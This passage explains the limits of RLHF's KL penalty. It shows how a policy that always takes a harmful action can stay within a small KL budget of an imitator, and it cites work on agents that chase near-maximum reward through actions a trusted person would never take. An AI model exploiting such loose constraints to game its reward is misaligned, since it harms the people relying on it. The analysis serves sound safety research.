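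If an imitator is trained on a million harmless actions and no harmful ones, Laplace's rule, a standard Bayesian method, gives the next action about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The KL divergence from a person who never acts harmfully to this imitator is 0.000001 nats, so the two are almost identical by that measure. But RLHF uses the divergence from the policy to the imitator, which is just 13.8 nats for a policy that always takes the harmful action. Any KL limit above 13.8 nats therefore permits that policy. With a billion harmless examples, the divergence is still only 20.7 nats.

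*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports the same pattern in a formal model. A developer needs a fairly tight KL limit to stop an agent from reaching nearly the maximum reward, which might require something the trusted person would never do. More training data allows that limit to rise only extremely slowly. This result is directly relevant to choosing a KL budget, but it appeared seven years after Jaques and colleagues first used the KL penalty, and only months before many teams training reasoning models began to remove it.

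Lambert describes later work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) on training without the penalty. They found that among the many policies that can solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model in KL divergence, because it learns from the policy's own outputs. The divergence on the new task's prompts also accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. This may explain why dropping the penalty often did less damage than its original purpose would suggest, as the teams that dropped it in early 2025 had already found by trying it.
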